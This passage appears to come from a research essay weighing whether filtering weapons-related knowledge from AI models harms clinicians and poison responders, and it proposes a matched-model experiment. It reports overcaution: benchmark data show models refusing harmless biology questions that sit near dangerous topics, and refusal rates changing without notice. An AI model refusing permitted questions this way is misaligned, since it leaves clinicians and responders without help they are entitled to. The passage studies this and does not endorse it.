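Rao and colleagues write that healthcare workers increasingly use general-purpose models, and *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* (2026) describes rapid uptake among infectious-disease specialists. Neither gives figures for how many use them or how often. The second cites several thousand papers mentioning ChatGPT, which is evidence of researchers' interest but little evidence of how doctors use it when treating patients.

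This makes it hard to assess the worry that AI will displace older sources. If doctors stop calling poison centres because an AI assistant usually answers well, a filter could do harm when the poison is rare. Supporters of filtering can reply that poison centres still exist and that a developer could train a model to refer every unexplained poisoning to a centre. That would help if the model recognised that the poisoning was unexplained. No study seems to have measured whether AI has reduced calls to poison centres.

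The evidence on refusals is better, at least for biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions written by specialists. Of these questions, 144 were harmless, though some were close to dangerous topics. Many models answered all 144, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. The harmless questions that models refused were mostly the ones close to dangerous topics.

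Responders could easily ask questions of that kind, such as how long spores remain dangerous in a building. So the average may understate the problem for them, but the test does not report results for emergency questions. It also does not yet cover chemical or radiological topics, such as nerve agents and polonium. There seems to be no published count of how often models have refused clinicians or rescuers during a real incident.

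The test also shows that refusals can change without notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% over three months, after Google added a new safeguard. The safeguard did not affect its answers to harmless questions. In the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous questions. A hospital that checks an assistant therefore can't be sure of getting the same answers a few months later.

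### A test with matched models

A direct test would need a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. EleutherAI has such a pair for biology, so researchers could begin with anthrax. They would have to use the same material to train both models to hold a conversation, and check that the unfiltered one can diagnose common diseases. Otherwise both would fail and the comparison would be useless. For nerve agents and radiation, a developer would have to train a new pair.

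The patients' cases should not be in the models' training data. Poison centres have unpublished records of pesticide poisonings, and specialists could write new cases for the agents that almost nobody has treated. The researchers would release each patient's notes hour by hour, so that at each point the model had only what the staff knew then. The notes should include the mistakes, such as a report of an explosion or a remark that the patient uses drugs.

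The researchers would mix these patients with a much larger number who had similar symptoms from overdoses, influenza, stomach infections or spider bites. A thousand would be reasonable. If a model raised a false alarm for ten of the thousand, its actual false-alarm rate would probably be between about 0.5% and 2%.

Every hour, the researchers would ask the model the same neutral questions about what the cause might be and which test to do next, without mentioning weapons. Time to suspicion would run until the model first gave the right class of agent a high enough probability to justify a test. Without a limit on false alarms, a model could get a perfect time by flagging a nerve agent in every case. The researchers should therefore set each model's threshold so that the same share of lookalikes, say one in 100, triggers an alarm before they compare the times.

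Each model would go through the cases twice, once alone and once with software that searched a toxicology library using only the patient's notes. The software would choose the passages because a passage chosen by hand would give away the answer. The main possible results are below.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both models suspect the agent equally early | The filter costs little in recognition |
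| The filtered model is later alone but catches up with the library | A database could make up for the loss |
| The filtered model is later even with the library | Responders would need a model that had learned the material |
| Neither model suspects the agent before the staff did | Filtering makes little difference yet, because neither model helps |

This would still measure only the models. A second experiment could randomly assign clinicians to work through the same cases with the filtered model, the unfiltered model or their usual sources, and record when they ordered the right test. Some would never consult the assistant, and others would ignore its advice. Language models can also make poor use of good advice. When Luebbert and colleagues gave their language models the statistical model's predictions, the language models' answers were less accurate than the predictions.
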